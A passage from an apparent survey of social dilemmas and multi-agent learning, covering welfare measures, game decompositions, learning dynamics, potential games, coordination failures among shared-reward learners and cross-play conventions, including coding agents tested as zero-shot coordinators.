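Two older measures describe what the group loses if nobody changes the incentives. The price of anarchy is the highest possible welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium. The price of stability divides it by the welfare of the best equilibrium. A ratio of 1 means no loss. The table again includes only equilibria in which no player randomises.

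| Game | Selfishness level | Self-interest level | Price of stability | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak pot | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.5 | 0.75 | 3 | 3 |
| Snowdrift | 1 | 0.67 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Stag Hunt | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 4 |
| Choice of file format | 0 | none | 1 | 1.33 |
| Harmony | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The weak pot is the same Prisoner's Dilemma with 3 coins added to every payoff. The extra coins don't change any agent's incentives, and both levels stay the same, but the prices fall from 3 to 1.5. This makes the prices hard to interpret in learning environments, where the zero point of the reward is often arbitrary. If the banker charged each agent 4 coins to play the weak pot, equilibrium welfare would be zero and the prices would be undefined.

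Snowdrift has a higher selfishness level than the Prisoner's Dilemma but lower prices of anarchy and stability. A lone defector gains 1 in both games, but in Snowdrift the group loses only 1 as a result. Agents therefore need to give welfare more weight before they stop defecting, but the group also loses less at equilibrium. Apt and Schäfer prove that a game can combine any selfishness level above 0 with any price of stability above 1. They construct a Prisoner's Dilemma for each combination, using T to set the selfishness level and P to set the price of stability. However, the price of stability is 1 exactly when the selfishness level is 0.

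The Stag Hunt has a higher price of anarchy than the Prisoner's Dilemma, but its price of stability and selfishness level indicate no problem. This disagreement mirrors the earlier dispute about the game, because the price of anarchy depends on the worst equilibrium and the other two measures depend on the best.

Apt and Schäfer considered a stricter selfishness level that would require every equilibrium to have the highest welfare. In the Stag Hunt, mutual defection remains an equilibrium until a exceeds 1, which corresponds to s = 2/3, the game's self-interest level. In the file-format game, the two programs always receive the same return, so no amount of sharing removes the worse equilibrium, and the stricter level would be infinite even though the game has no conflict of interest. Apt and Schäfer found the stricter level unpromising because of coordination games like this one.

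### Splitting a game into common interest and conflict

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, split any two-player game into two simpler ones. In one, both players receive the average of their original returns. In the other, each receives half the difference between its own return and the other's, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Adding the two parts restores the original game. For the weak pot, the split is:

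| Who pays | Returns | Common-interest part | Conflict part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 0, 0 |
| First agent only | 3, 7 | 5, 5 | −2, +2 |
| Neither | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |

An agent that pays 4 coins gains 2(f − 1) in the common-interest part, where f is the multiplier, and loses 2 in the conflict part. At f = 1.5, the gain is 1, so paying leaves the agent 1 worse off. At f = 3.5, the gain is 5, so paying leaves it 3 better off. The conflict part is the same in both games, and the first is a dilemma because the common-interest gain is too small to offset the loss.

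Kalai and Kalai use the split to calculate what each player should receive if the two can make binding agreements and pay each other. A player's cooperative-competitive (coco) value is the highest payoff in the common-interest part plus the payoff the player can guarantee itself in the conflict part. In the weak pot, each agent's coco value is 6 + 0 = 6.

The coco value is more informative when the players are unequal. In Kalai and Kalai's example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80, and split the customers if they choose the same place. One earns $3 per customer and the other $1. The beach is the dominant choice for both, so they earn $300 and $100. Together they would earn $680 if the $3 vendor went to the beach and the other to the airport. The coco value gives the $3 vendor $440 and the other $240, so the vendor at the beach pays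 the one at the airport $160.

The method assumes that players care only about expected money. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) explains that the value also applies only to two players, because the theory of what a player can guarantee itself in a zero-sum game does not carry over to three. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) extends the value to larger groups and Markov games by comparing what each coalition can earn with what everyone outside it earns.

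Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, split games differently. They first remove the nonstrategic part, which is the part of an agent's payoff that depends only on the others' actions. In the weak pot, which is a Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent averages 6.5 coins across its two actions if the other pays and 3.5 if the other keeps. Subtracting these averages leaves +0.5 for keeping and −0.5 for paying.

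The remaining incentives then divide into a potential part and a harmonic part. In the potential part, the players act as if they were all maximising one shared function. In the harmonic part, their incentives lead them to cycle through their actions, as in rock-paper-scissors. Like every symmetric two-action game, the weak pot has no harmonic part, so the agents' incentives match those of a common-interest game in which the best outcome is for both to keep their coins.

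The 3 coins that an agent gains when the other pays belong entirely to the nonstrategic part of the game. Candogan and colleagues show that this part doesn't affect which outcomes are equilibria but strongly affects how good those equilibria are. A game without a harmonic part can therefore still be a severe dilemma. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) uses the decomposition to define a score that is 0 exactly when a game is harmonic. This score cannot distinguish the Prisoner's Dilemma from Harmony, since neither has a harmonic part.

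### Unequal players and other kinds of welfare

If the first player's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma double, so that mutual cooperation gives 6 and 3, self-interested players still act the same way. But the first player now gains 2 by defecting while the group loses only 1, so the selfishness level rises from 0.5 to 2 and the self-interest level falls from 0.75 to 0.6. The second player's appeal factor is 0.2. Both levels reflect only the player who is harder to persuade to cooperate, and both assume that a unit of reward is worth the same to everyone.

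Equal sharing can also make players give away more than necessary. Willis and colleagues describe three players in a ring, where defecting earns a player 1 and cooperating gives 3 to the next player. If everyone shares equally with both others, each can keep at most 3/5 of its reward before defecting pays more than cooperating. If each shares only with the player whose cooperation benefits it, each can keep up to 3/4. They call the largest share that players can keep under any such arrangement the general self-interest level. A standard optimisation method can find it, but the number of conditions to check more than doubles with every added player.

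The transfer arrangement that lets players keep the most of their own rewards is not necessarily fair. When Willis and colleagues triple one player's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives the players 9 and 3 before transfers and 6 each afterwards. They suggest measuring fairness separately.

Equal sharing also cannot assign different roles to identical players. In Too Many Cooks in Prison, s = 3/5 makes each of the three best outcomes an equilibrium but does not determine which player defects. If the players agree in advance who defects and tailor the transfers to make each player's role dominant, the level is 3/11.

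All of these values are based on welfare defined as the sum of returns. The guarantee that s = 1/n resolves any dilemma depends on this definition, because equal sharing makes every agent maximise the sum. If welfare were instead the return of the worst-off agent, equal sharing would not make agents maximise it. Apt and Schäfer leave that case to future work.

### Measures for Markov games

Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, propose calling a Markov game a social dilemma if its price of anarchy is above 1. They apply this definition to InvestESG, a simulation of companies and investors under climate risk, and estimate a price of anarchy close to 1 with the default settings. Even investors trained to care almost only about companies' environmental and social scores ended up with about the same total wealth as ordinary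 investors. A clear gap appeared when they made spending on climate mitigation 70 times as effective.

The proposed test is broader than their definition for one-shot games, which also requires that agents gain by defecting against cooperators. The Stag Hunt passes the test, with a price of anarchy of 4, but does not meet that requirement. Even a common-reward game passes if it has one bad equilibrium. A price of anarchy above 1 therefore does not prove a conflict of interest, and neither do the four inequalities.

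Roesch and colleagues extend the selfishness level to two-player Markov games. They treat each state in which the agents face a dilemma as a one-shot game and take the highest level among those states, so a single state that allows severe exploitation determines the result. The level was too complex to compute in their experiments on Cleanup and Harvest, two environments in which agents gather apples, so they set a by hand. Setting a = 100 noticeably improved welfare. At that setting, an agent weights its own reward by 101 and every other agent's by 100, which is almost a common reward. The experiments do not test whether the selfishness level predicts how much sharing agents need. Researchers can estimate the self-interest level by training agents at different settings of s.

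Another approach looks at the direction in which an agent is learning. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) defines a conflict using gradients, the directions in which small changes to a policy raise a return fastest. A conflict exists if

∇Uᵢ · ∇W < 0

where both gradients are with respect to agent i's own policy. A negative product means that the changes that most improve the agent's return make the group worse off.

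In a one-shot game with two actions, an agent's policy is its probability of cooperating. In the weak pot, paying more often always lowers the agent's return and raises welfare, so the conflict is permanent. Cooperating more often always raises welfare in the Stag Hunt and Snowdrift too, but the agent's best response switches between defecting and cooperating when the other player's probability of cooperating crosses one half. The Stag Hunt therefore has a conflict only when the other player cooperates less than half the time, and Snowdrift only when the other player cooperates more than half the time. By this measure, two learners can move into or out of conflict during training even though the payoffs never change.

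## What self-interested learners converge to in each kind of game

Whether a learner moves towards cooperation or away from it depends on how often the other players cooperate. Suppose a share p of them does. In a symmetric two-action game, a cooperator then expects pR + (1 − p)S and a defector expects pT + (1 − p)P, so cooperating earns more by

g(p) = p(R − T) + (1 − p)(S − P)

Greed and fear both enter g with a negative sign, with greed weighted by the probability of meeting a cooperator and fear by the probability of meeting a defector. A learner that follows its own reward cooperates more often when g is positive and less often when g is negative.

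### From a learning rule to an equation

Cross learning, a very simple rule from 1973, makes this precise. An agent cooperates with probability x. After each round it makes the action it has just taken more likely, in proportion to the reward r, which must lie between 0 and 1. If it cooperated, x rises by r(1 − x). If it defected, x falls by rx. Since it cooperates with probability x and defects with probability 1 − x, the expected change in x is

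x(1 − x) × (expected reward for cooperating − expected reward for defecting) = x(1 − x)g(p)

With very small steps, this becomes the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how a type that earns more than average spreads through a population. In the biological reading, x is the share of the population that cooperates, and p equals x because the members meet one another. Barfuss and colleagues explain that a population with a mix of types corresponds to one agent with a mix of action probabilities. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) point out in *Evolutionary game theory* that the equation assumes an infinitely large population, random meetings and no mutation.

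Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin proved the link to Cross learning in 1997. In a survey of multi-agent learning dynamics, Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues checked it by simulating pairs of Cross learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and a zero-sum game. With the updates scaled down by a factor of 1,000, the learners followed the predicted paths closely.

Gradient ascent is the other standard model. Each agent changes its probability of cooperating at a rate equal to g(p), without the factor x(1 − x), and stops at 0 or 1. An agent moves in the same direction under both models, but a replicator learner slows down as it approaches 0 or 1.

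### Four games, four outcomes

Because g is a straight line in p, its values at p = 0 and p = 1 determine the outcome. The Stag Hunt below has P = 2 instead of the earlier P = 1, which makes hunting hares more attractive. The other payoffs are unchanged.

| Game | R, S, T, P | g(p) | Where a large population ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 0, 4, 1 | −1 | everyone defects |
| Snowdrift | 3, 1, 4, 0 | 1 − 2p | half cooperate |
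| Stag Hunt | 4, 0, 3, 2 | 3p − 2 | everyone cooperates if more than 2/3 did at the start; everyone defects if fewer did |
| Harmony | 4, 1, 3, 0 | 1 | everyone cooperates |

These outcomes assume that both actions are present at the start, since the replicator equation cannot bring back an action that nobody takes. They also assume that learners have no memory. Learners that remember past rounds have more strategies and can reach different outcomes.

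Setting g to zero gives the share at which the two actions earn the same:

p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

In the Stag Hunt, p* = 2/(1 + 2) = 2/3. Above this threshold, cooperating has the higher payoff, so cooperation spreads and its payoff rises further, while below it cooperation dies out. Cooperation therefore has the smaller basin of attraction (the set of starting points that lead to an outcome), covering a third of all possible starting shares. *Individual perception dynamics in drunk games* is one of several papers that chart the four games from an even start. From there, a Stag Hunt leads to cooperation only if R − T is larger than P − S.

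In Snowdrift, the same formula gives p* = 1/2, but g is positive below this point and negative above it. The share of cooperators therefore moves toward 1/2 from either side, so the mixture is stable.

Two separate learners behave differently from one large population. *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games* (Singh, Kearns and Mansour, 2013) analysed pairs of gradient learners in every two-player, two-action game. In Snowdrift, such a pair almost always ends with one agent cooperating and the other defecting. Suppose the first agent starts by cooperating with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.5. The second gains by cooperating less, and once it does, the first gains by cooperating more. The first ends up cooperating and gets 1, while the second defects and gets 4. Only a pair with exactly equal starting probabilities ends with both agents cooperating half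 the time, for an expected return of 2 each. Average cooperation is 50% in both cases, so that rate alone can't distinguish them, although total welfare is 5 in the first and 4 in the second.

The threshold in the Stag Hunt also changes when there are two learners. The gradient equations show that both end up cooperating if their starting probabilities of cooperating add up to more than 4/3. An agent that starts at 0.5 can therefore still learn to cooperate if its partner starts above 0.84. If all starting probabilities are equally likely, 2/9 of pairs (about 22%) reach mutual cooperation.

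### Why learners settle down even in a dilemma

Learners settle down in all four games, even when their interests are not aligned, because symmetric two-action games have no harmonic part. The players therefore act as if they were all maximising one shared function, called the potential function. It gives each outcome a number Φ. When one player alone changes its action, Φ changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley developed the theory of potential games in 1996.

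To find Φ for a symmetric two-action game, let Φ be 0 when both players defect. If one player switches to cooperating, its payoff changes by S − P, so Φ becomes S − P. If the other then switches too, its payoff changes by R − T, so Φ becomes (S − P) + (R − T). Because the game is symmetric, the result is the same whichever player switches first, so this construction works for any values of R, S, T and P.

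| Game | Φ with 0, 1 and 2 cooperators | Welfare with 0, 1 and 2 cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0, −1, −2 | 2, 4, 6 |
| Snowdrift | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 5, 6 |
| Stag Hunt | 0, −2, −1 | 4, 3, 8 |
| Harmony | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 4, 8 |

Self-interested learners increase the potential function Φ, whether or not welfare also increases. In Harmony, welfare rises with Φ, while in the Prisoner's Dilemma every step that raises Φ lowers welfare. In the Stag Hunt, Φ has local maxima at mutual cooperation and mutual defection. It is higher at mutual defection, even though welfare there is half as high.

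Sandholm (1997), in *Potential Games with Continuous Player Sets*, extended the theory to large populations. He showed that a wide range of learning processes increase the potential, and that every game with one population and two actions has a potential. Welfare is guaranteed to rise with the potential only in special cases, such as when players who meet always receive the same payoff. In his traffic example, drivers who keep switching to faster routes increase the potential and reach an equilibrium, but the equilibrium may not minimise total travel time because no driver accounts for the delay they cause others.

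The linear public goods game shows where potential and welfare part ways. With n agents, c coins each and a multiplier f, an agent's return is

uᵢ = (f/n − 1) × (all coins paid in) + c + (coins the others paid in)

The first term is the potential, which is the same for every agent. The other two terms are nonstrategic because they count towards welfare but do not affect what agent i learns. Adding one coin to the pot changes the potential by f/n − 1 and welfare by f − 1. These changes have opposite signs when f is between 1 and n. In the weak pot, each coin that an agent learns to keep raises the potential by 0.25 and lowers welfare by 0.5. A linear public goods game is a dilemma exactly when learners that increase the potential reduce welfare.

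### What researchers have proved

The simplest convergence result is that, in a game with finitely many outcomes and a potential Φ, players reach a Nash equilibrium if they keep switching, one at a time, to actions that earn them more. Each switch raises Φ, so no outcome can recur and the switching must stop. It stops only when no player can gain by changing its own action, which is what makes the final outcome a Nash equilibrium.

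Snowdrift players who switch to their best responses at the same time, rather than in turn, can cycle forever. If both start by defecting, both switch to cooperating, then both switch back to defecting, and so on. Learners that change their action probabilities in small steps avoid this problem.

Another classic process is fictitious play, in which each player tracks how often the others have taken each action and responds as if they will keep doing so. Monderer and Shapley (1996), in *Fictitious play property for games with identical interests*, proved that it leads to equilibrium in every game with "identical interests". They use this term for any game in which the players' best responses match those of some game with identical payoffs, even if the players' own payoffs differ. This includes the Prisoner's Dilemma, because giving both players Φ as their payoff leaves every best response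 unchanged.

In games with two players and two actions each, convergence doesn't require a shared potential. Monderer and Sela note that fictitious play converges in all such games except degenerate cases with ties. This includes zero-sum games, so convergence in a game this small is no evidence that the players' interests are aligned. Singh and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for gradient ascent, in which either the two agents' policies converge to an equilibrium or the policies keep cycling while average payoffs converge to those of an equilibrium. The policies never cycle in symmetric games. The proof assumes that steps are very small or shrinking, and that agents know the payoffs and each other's current action probabilities.

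For games with many states, the main result comes from *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021). A Markov potential game has, for each starting state, a function Φ of all the agents' policies. When one agent alone changes its policy, Φ changes by exactly as much as that agent's expected return. Common-reward games are a special case.

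The proof uses the fact that an agent's own return and Φ have the same gradient with respect to that agent's policy. So when all agents simultaneously take a gradient step on their own returns, together they take one gradient step on Φ. With a small enough learning rate, Φ keeps rising until its gradient is close to zero. At that point, no agent can gain much by changing its policy alone.

Leonardos and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions, agents that all observe the state, and policies that store a separate probability for every action in every state. If the agents know their exact gradients, then within a number of updates proportional to 1/ε², they pass through a set of policies at which no agent can gain more than ε by deviating. If they estimate gradients from sampled play and keep exploring, the bound is proportional to 1/ε⁶.

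The theorem guarantees an equilibrium, but that equilibrium may not maximize Φ, let alone welfare. This can happen even when all players receive the same reward, as in the file-format game. If fewer than 3/7 of the population start with the new format, everyone settles on the old one and earns 3 instead of 4. Leonardos and colleagues leave open how far welfare at the worst equilibrium of a Markov potential game can fall below the optimum.

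It is also hard to tell from the individual states whether a Markov game has a potential. In one of Leonardos and colleagues' examples, agent A receives 2 per step in one state and agent B receives 2 per step in the other. Each agent picks 0 or 1, and the game changes state if the picks differ. The picks don't affect the current reward, so each state on its own has a trivial potential. But the agent that is currently earning wants the picks to match, while the other wants them to differ. No pair of fixed choices is therefore an equilibrium, so the whole game has no potential. Conversely, a Markov potential game can contain a zero-sum state if each agent later receives what the other earned there.

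If the game in every state has a potential and the agents' actions do not influence which state comes next, then the whole game has a potential. Many shared-resource environments fail the second condition, because what agents harvest now affects what is left later. These environments may still have a potential, but researchers must show this another way.

Recent work relaxes other assumptions. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) covers games in which a function tracks each agent's gains with an error of at most α. Its measure of success, Nash regret, is the total agents could have gained by deviating during training. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) covers agents that see only part of the state, provided their dynamics are decoupled. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning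 in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) studies another special class, in which each agent's state evolves independently of the others'. All three still aim for some equilibrium rather than the best one.

Self-interested learners are not guaranteed to converge to an equilibrium in general Markov games. Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo note in *Dynamics in near potential games* that, even with only one state, simple learning processes fail to reach an equilibrium outside a few restrictive classes of games. Leonardos and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that any practical algorithm will always converge.

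### Exploration, step size and small gaps

Real learners explore, take steps of finite size and stop after limited training, and each of these can hide the predicted outcome. The effect is largest when the two actions earn nearly the same, as in the public goods game when f is close to n.

A common way to explore is softmax, or Boltzmann, exploration, in which an agent usually picks the action with the higher estimated value but sometimes picks the other. A temperature τ controls how often. *Learning against Learning*, a dissertation on the dynamics of these algorithms, relates Q-learning with very small steps to the replicator equation with an added exploration term. In the two-player pot, the gain from paying, g, is the same whatever the other agent does, and the agent settles at a probability of paying of

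1 / (1 + e^(−g/τ))

| Multiplier f | Gain from paying 4 coins | Incentives | How often agents pay at τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −1 | dilemma | 12% |
| 1.9 | −0.2 | dilemma | 40% |
| 2.1 | +0.2 | aligned | 60% |
| 3 | +2 | aligned | 98% |

At f = 2.1, agents keep their coins 40% of the time even though paying is best for both of them. A researcher could mistake this for a partly unsolved dilemma. Lowering the temperature to 0.05 moves the two middle rows apart, to 2% and 98%.

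A small gap also slows learning. Suppose a Cross learner scales its updates by 0.001 and divides its rewards by 12 to keep them between 0 and 1. The replicator equation predicts that going from paying half the time to paying 95% of the time takes about 18,000 rounds at f = 3, about 180,000 at f = 2.1, and about 1.8 million at f = 2.01. Larger steps speed up learning but make the outcome depend more on luck. After a few well-rewarded rounds of keeping its coins, an agent may pay so rarely that it has little chance to learn that paying earns more.

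Leonardos and colleagues' experiment shows how much the learning rate matters. Eight agents repeatedly choose among four locations. Each agent's reward is the number of agents at its location multiplied by that location's fixed weight, so agents earn more when others join them, and they all prefer the same location. But if more than four gather at one location, the game moves to a "distancing" state, where everyone's reward is much lower. It returns to the normal state only when no location holds more than two agents.

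With a learning rate of 0.0001, the agents reached the expected equilibrium in all ten runs. In the normal state, four went to each of the two best locations, and in the distancing state they spread out two to a location. The agents converged faster when each had its own learning rate, between 0.00005 and 0.0005. At 0.001, they did not converge consistently. The theorem guarantees convergence only for rates up to about 0.00000001, thousands of times smaller than the rates that worked. The failure at 0.001 is not evidence about the agents' incentives, since the game was the same in every run.

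Noise can also move a population from one equilibrium to another. Roca and colleagues describe an earlier result for the Stag Hunt in which everyone plays everyone else between updates and players occasionally change their action at random. In the long run, the population favours the safer equilibrium, which in the version above is hunting hares, where Φ is higher. In a different model, where each player meets only one other between updates, the population favours hunting stag.

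Their calculations show that too few interactions can reverse the outcome even in a Harmony game. In their model, pairs of players meet and collect payoffs. Then one player, chosen with probability proportional to its payoff, reproduces and replaces another chosen at random. The payoffs were R = 1, S = 0.25, T = 0.75 and P = 0.01, so cooperating was always the better choice. With ten or more meetings between updates, cooperators took over from almost any starting mix, as the replicator equation predicts. With only one meeting, defectors took over from almost any starting mix, because only the two players who have just met can reproduce, and if one cooperated and the other defected, the defector is three times as likely to reproduce. This resembles keeping only the higher scorer from each pair, which also favours defection in a Harmony game.

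## Why learners with the same interests still fail

Agents that all receive the same reward prefer the same outcome, but they often fail to learn to reach it. Convergence proofs guarantee only that they reach some equilibrium, not necessarily the best one. Training is also difficult because partners may act at random or have different habits, an agent's reward may barely depend on its own actions, and some information may be visible only to a partner.

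### Averaging over a partner that explores

The standard example is the climbing game from *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998). Each of two agents picks A, B or C, and both receive the number in the table.

| | Other picks A | Other picks B | Other picks C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| **B** | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.7 |
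| **C** | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.7 |

Both agents do best if both pick A. Early in training, however, each agent's partner picks more or less at random, so the agent learns the average reward of each action. C has the highest average for both agents. For the agent that picks the column, the averages are −6.3 for A, −7.7 for B and 3.7 for C.

The learners therefore begin by both picking C, which earns them 5. This is not an equilibrium, because the row agent can get 6 by switching to B. The column agent can then raise the reward to 7 by also switching to B. In Claus and Boutilier's simulations, the learners climbed from 5 to 7 this way and stayed there. An agent that tries A alone drops the reward from 7 to −30, so the two would have to switch to A together. If both agents pick A with the same probability and split the rest evenly between B and C, A has the highest average reward for both only when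 that probability exceeds about 65%.

*Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the same climb and calls the problem by its usual name, relative overgeneralisation, in which agents prefer a worse equilibrium because its actions do better on average against a partner's arbitrary choices. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, point out that this requires at least three actions per agent. That is true when the agents' rewards are identical, but two actions are enough in a Stag Hunt, where rewards can differ. With R = 4, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 2, hunting stag averages 2 against a random partner and hunting hares averages 2.5.

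More information does not solve the problem by itself. Claus and Boutilier also tested joint-action learners, which learn a separate value for each of the nine combinations. They can record that A with A yields 11, but they still weight each combination by how often the partner has chosen its action in that combination, so they end up with much the same averages. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about central critics, a popular design in which one network receives all agents' actions and evaluates them during training. In the climbing game, a central critic gives each agent the same expected policy update as a separate critic would.

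What does help is to stop averaging. An optimistic learner keeps the best reward it has ever received for each action:

Q(a) ← max(Q(a), r)

In the climbing game, the row agent's estimates become 11 for A, 7 for B and 5 for C, so it picks A. The column agent also picks A. In effect, each learner values an action as if its partner will eventually choose the best response to it, and treats bad results as effects of the partner's exploration.

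That assumption fails if the rewards themselves are random. Suppose B with B gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability. The average is still 7, but the optimistic estimate for B is now 14, and both agents pick it. Some learners use a milder form of optimism. A hysteretic learner raises its estimates quickly after good rewards and lowers them slowly after bad ones. Wei and Luke's lenient learners ignore most low rewards at first and gradually shift towards the average, because early low rewards are more likely to come from a partner that has not learned yet. A fourth method, recursive FMQ, mixes the best and the average reward according to how often the best one has occurred.

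Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat compared several of these methods over 500 trials each in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (2012). The table shows how often the agents ended on the best pair of actions.

| Method | Fixed rewards | Random reward for B with B | All rewards random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 16% | not tested | not tested |
| Optimistic | 100% | 7% | not tested |
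| Hysteretic | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Recursive FMQ | 100% | 100% | 58% |

The same problem affects deep reinforcement learning. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested the climbing game with three standard deep methods, which earned 6 or 7 a round. Two methods designed to improve exploration also earned 7. The researchers changed MAPPO, one of the standard methods, to ignore evidence that an action did worse than expected, and this version earned 11. It also beat strong alternatives on 13 of 19 tasks, which included simulated robots and the cooking game Overcooked, and matched them on the rest. On the robot tasks it learned more slowly at first because it discarded part of its data. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that random rewards can still mislead the modified method.

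Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give optimism a more formal basis. One version of their method values an action at

(1/β) × log(average of e^(β × reward))

A larger β gives more weight to high rewards, and as β approaches 0 the formula returns the ordinary average. With β = 1 and a random partner, the row agent's values in the climbing game are 9.9 for A, 6.2 for B and 3.9 for C. Zhang and colleagues report that learners using this formula coordinate better on cooperative benchmarks than ordinary learners or earlier optimistic ones.

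How agents explore can matter as much as how they update. If ten agents each explore 10% of the time, at least one is exploring in 65% of rounds. In Claus and Boutilier's penalty game, two of the three actions pay 10 if both agents choose the same one, but incur a penalty if each agent chooses a different one of the two. The third action is safe and pays 2 if both choose it. With a penalty of −25, the three standard deep methods in Zhao and colleagues' tests ended up earning 2 a round. Matignon and colleagues' ordinary Q-learners reached 10 in 97% of trials even with a penalty of −100, after the researchers had tuned how fast exploration declined. Changing a single setting of that schedule could make them fail. When agents get stuck on a safe action, that is therefore weak evidence about either the game or the learning method until someone has varied the exploration.

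### Incompatible conventions

Agents that reach a best outcome may have learned a habit that works only with their training partner. Claus and Boutilier had pairs of learners play a game with two actions that pays 10 if they match and 0 if they don't. The pairs coordinated quickly, about half of them on each action. If agents from different pairs were then paired at random, only about half of the new pairs would match, and the average payoff would be about 5.

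*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) adopts the philosopher David Lewis's definition of a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that solves a coordination problem with several possible solutions. Driving on the right is an example. To measure how much agents rely on conventions, researchers compare the self-play score, which agents earn with the partners they trained with, and the cross-play score, which they earn with partners from other training runs. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap as the average self-play score minus the average cross-play score. In the matching game, the gap is 10 − 5 = 5.

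Researchers have studied this problem most in the card game Hanabi. Players see everyone's cards but their own, and together they try to play each colour's cards in order from 1 to 5. On a turn, a player can play a card, discard one or give another player a hint, and the team loses a life for a wrong play. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) explains that hints are limited and use up a turn, so players rely on implicit conventions to convey more than a hint's literal content. The same hint about a card might mean "play this now" in one team and "keep this" in another.

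In the Hanabi challenge of 2020, policies that scored well together failed with partners from other training runs. *The Convention Gap* (2026) cites a related result from 2019 in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and divide the work of preparing and serving dishes. Agents trained with copies of themselves failed with people. In a narrow kitchen, for example, two cooks can avoid each other by both circling clockwise or both anticlockwise, but a cook used to one direction gets in the way of a partner used to the other. Everyone in these games wants the same score, so the failures don't come from a conflict of interest.

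Other-Play, a training method from 2020, discourages conventions that depend on arbitrary labels. Suppose the matching game had a third action that gives each agent 9 points if both choose it. The two 10-point actions are interchangeable, so an agent that can't tell which one a stranger prefers expects 5 points from either. It does better to choose the 9-point action, which stands out, and a stranger who reasons the same way will choose it too. *The Convention Gap* reports that Other-Play agents scored higher than ordinary self-play agents when playing Hanabi with people.

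Wolski and colleagues checked whether this holds when programmers implement the method differently. They trained 176 agents with 22 versions of Other-Play on Yokai, another cooperative card game, and kept the 11 versions that played competently with their own partners. Agents scored 4.89 on average with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from different versions. The result covers one game and one method, but it supports the common practice of testing only agents from different runs of the same program.

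In 2025, *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* showed that self-play does not always lead to incompatible habits. Agents trained with R2D2, an older deep-learning method, did much worse when paired with agents from other runs. The paper's own method, R3D2, also uses self-play but represents the game as text. Its agents scored about as well with agents from other runs as with their training partners, so the text representation seems to explain the difference.

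By November 2026, general-purpose language models had largely closed the gap on two benchmarks. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents, which are language models that can write, run and revise programs. The agents received the rules of a game and had to write a policy that would work with unfamiliar partners. They could not see the game's source code or use the internet, and they could test a policy only against itself. The table shows self-play and cross-play scores on three of the six kitchens in Overcooked V2, a harder version of Overcooked. The scores for policies trained with self-play and Other-Play come from earlier work.

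| Method | Demo Cook Simple | Grounded Coordination Simple | Test-time Simple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 172 / 36 | 154 / −55 | 145 / −81 |
| Other-Play | 149 / 47 | 122 / 4 | 121 / −3 |
| Code by Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 / 196 | 134 / 134 | 174 / 172 |

In the second kitchen, ordinary self-play has the higher self-play score but by far the lower cross-play score, so a developer who tested agents only with their training partners would pick the wrong method. The third kitchen requires partners to form a convention during play, which agents trained with earlier methods could not do.

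On Yokai with nine cards, ordinary learners scored 7.5 in self-play but 1.6 in cross-play, while policies by GPT-6 Astra scored 7.5 and 7.3. Policies from different model families also worked together in Overcooked V2. Memorised solutions probably don't explain the Overcooked result, because GPT-6 Astra could not correctly name any of the six kitchens.

The results for Hanabi are less settled. Chirra and colleagues gave the coding agents a written set of human conventions, and the resulting policies scored higher than earlier methods when paired with a bot that follows those conventions. Their self-play and cross-play scores were still lower than those of the best Hanabi agents. A hybrid agent trained through self-play but favoured the moves that the coding agents' policy would choose. It came close to the best agents on both scores and did better than any of them when paired with bots trained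 on human games. Agreeing on conventions in advance is an obvious remedy when interests coincide, since no player has a reason to break them.

### A reward that everyone shares

An agent learns less about its own actions from a common reward as the group grows. Radke and Tilbury (2023) analyse why in *Learning to Learn Group Alignment*. If one of N agents earns a reward r and all share it equally, each receives r/N. An agent in a large group therefore gets some reward at almost every step, whatever it does.

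Suppose each agent has a 10% chance of picking an apple at each step. An agent's own apple adds 1/N to its shared reward, while the other agents' apples make that reward fluctuate with a standard deviation of 0.3√(N − 1)/N. The ratio of the agent's own effect to this noise is
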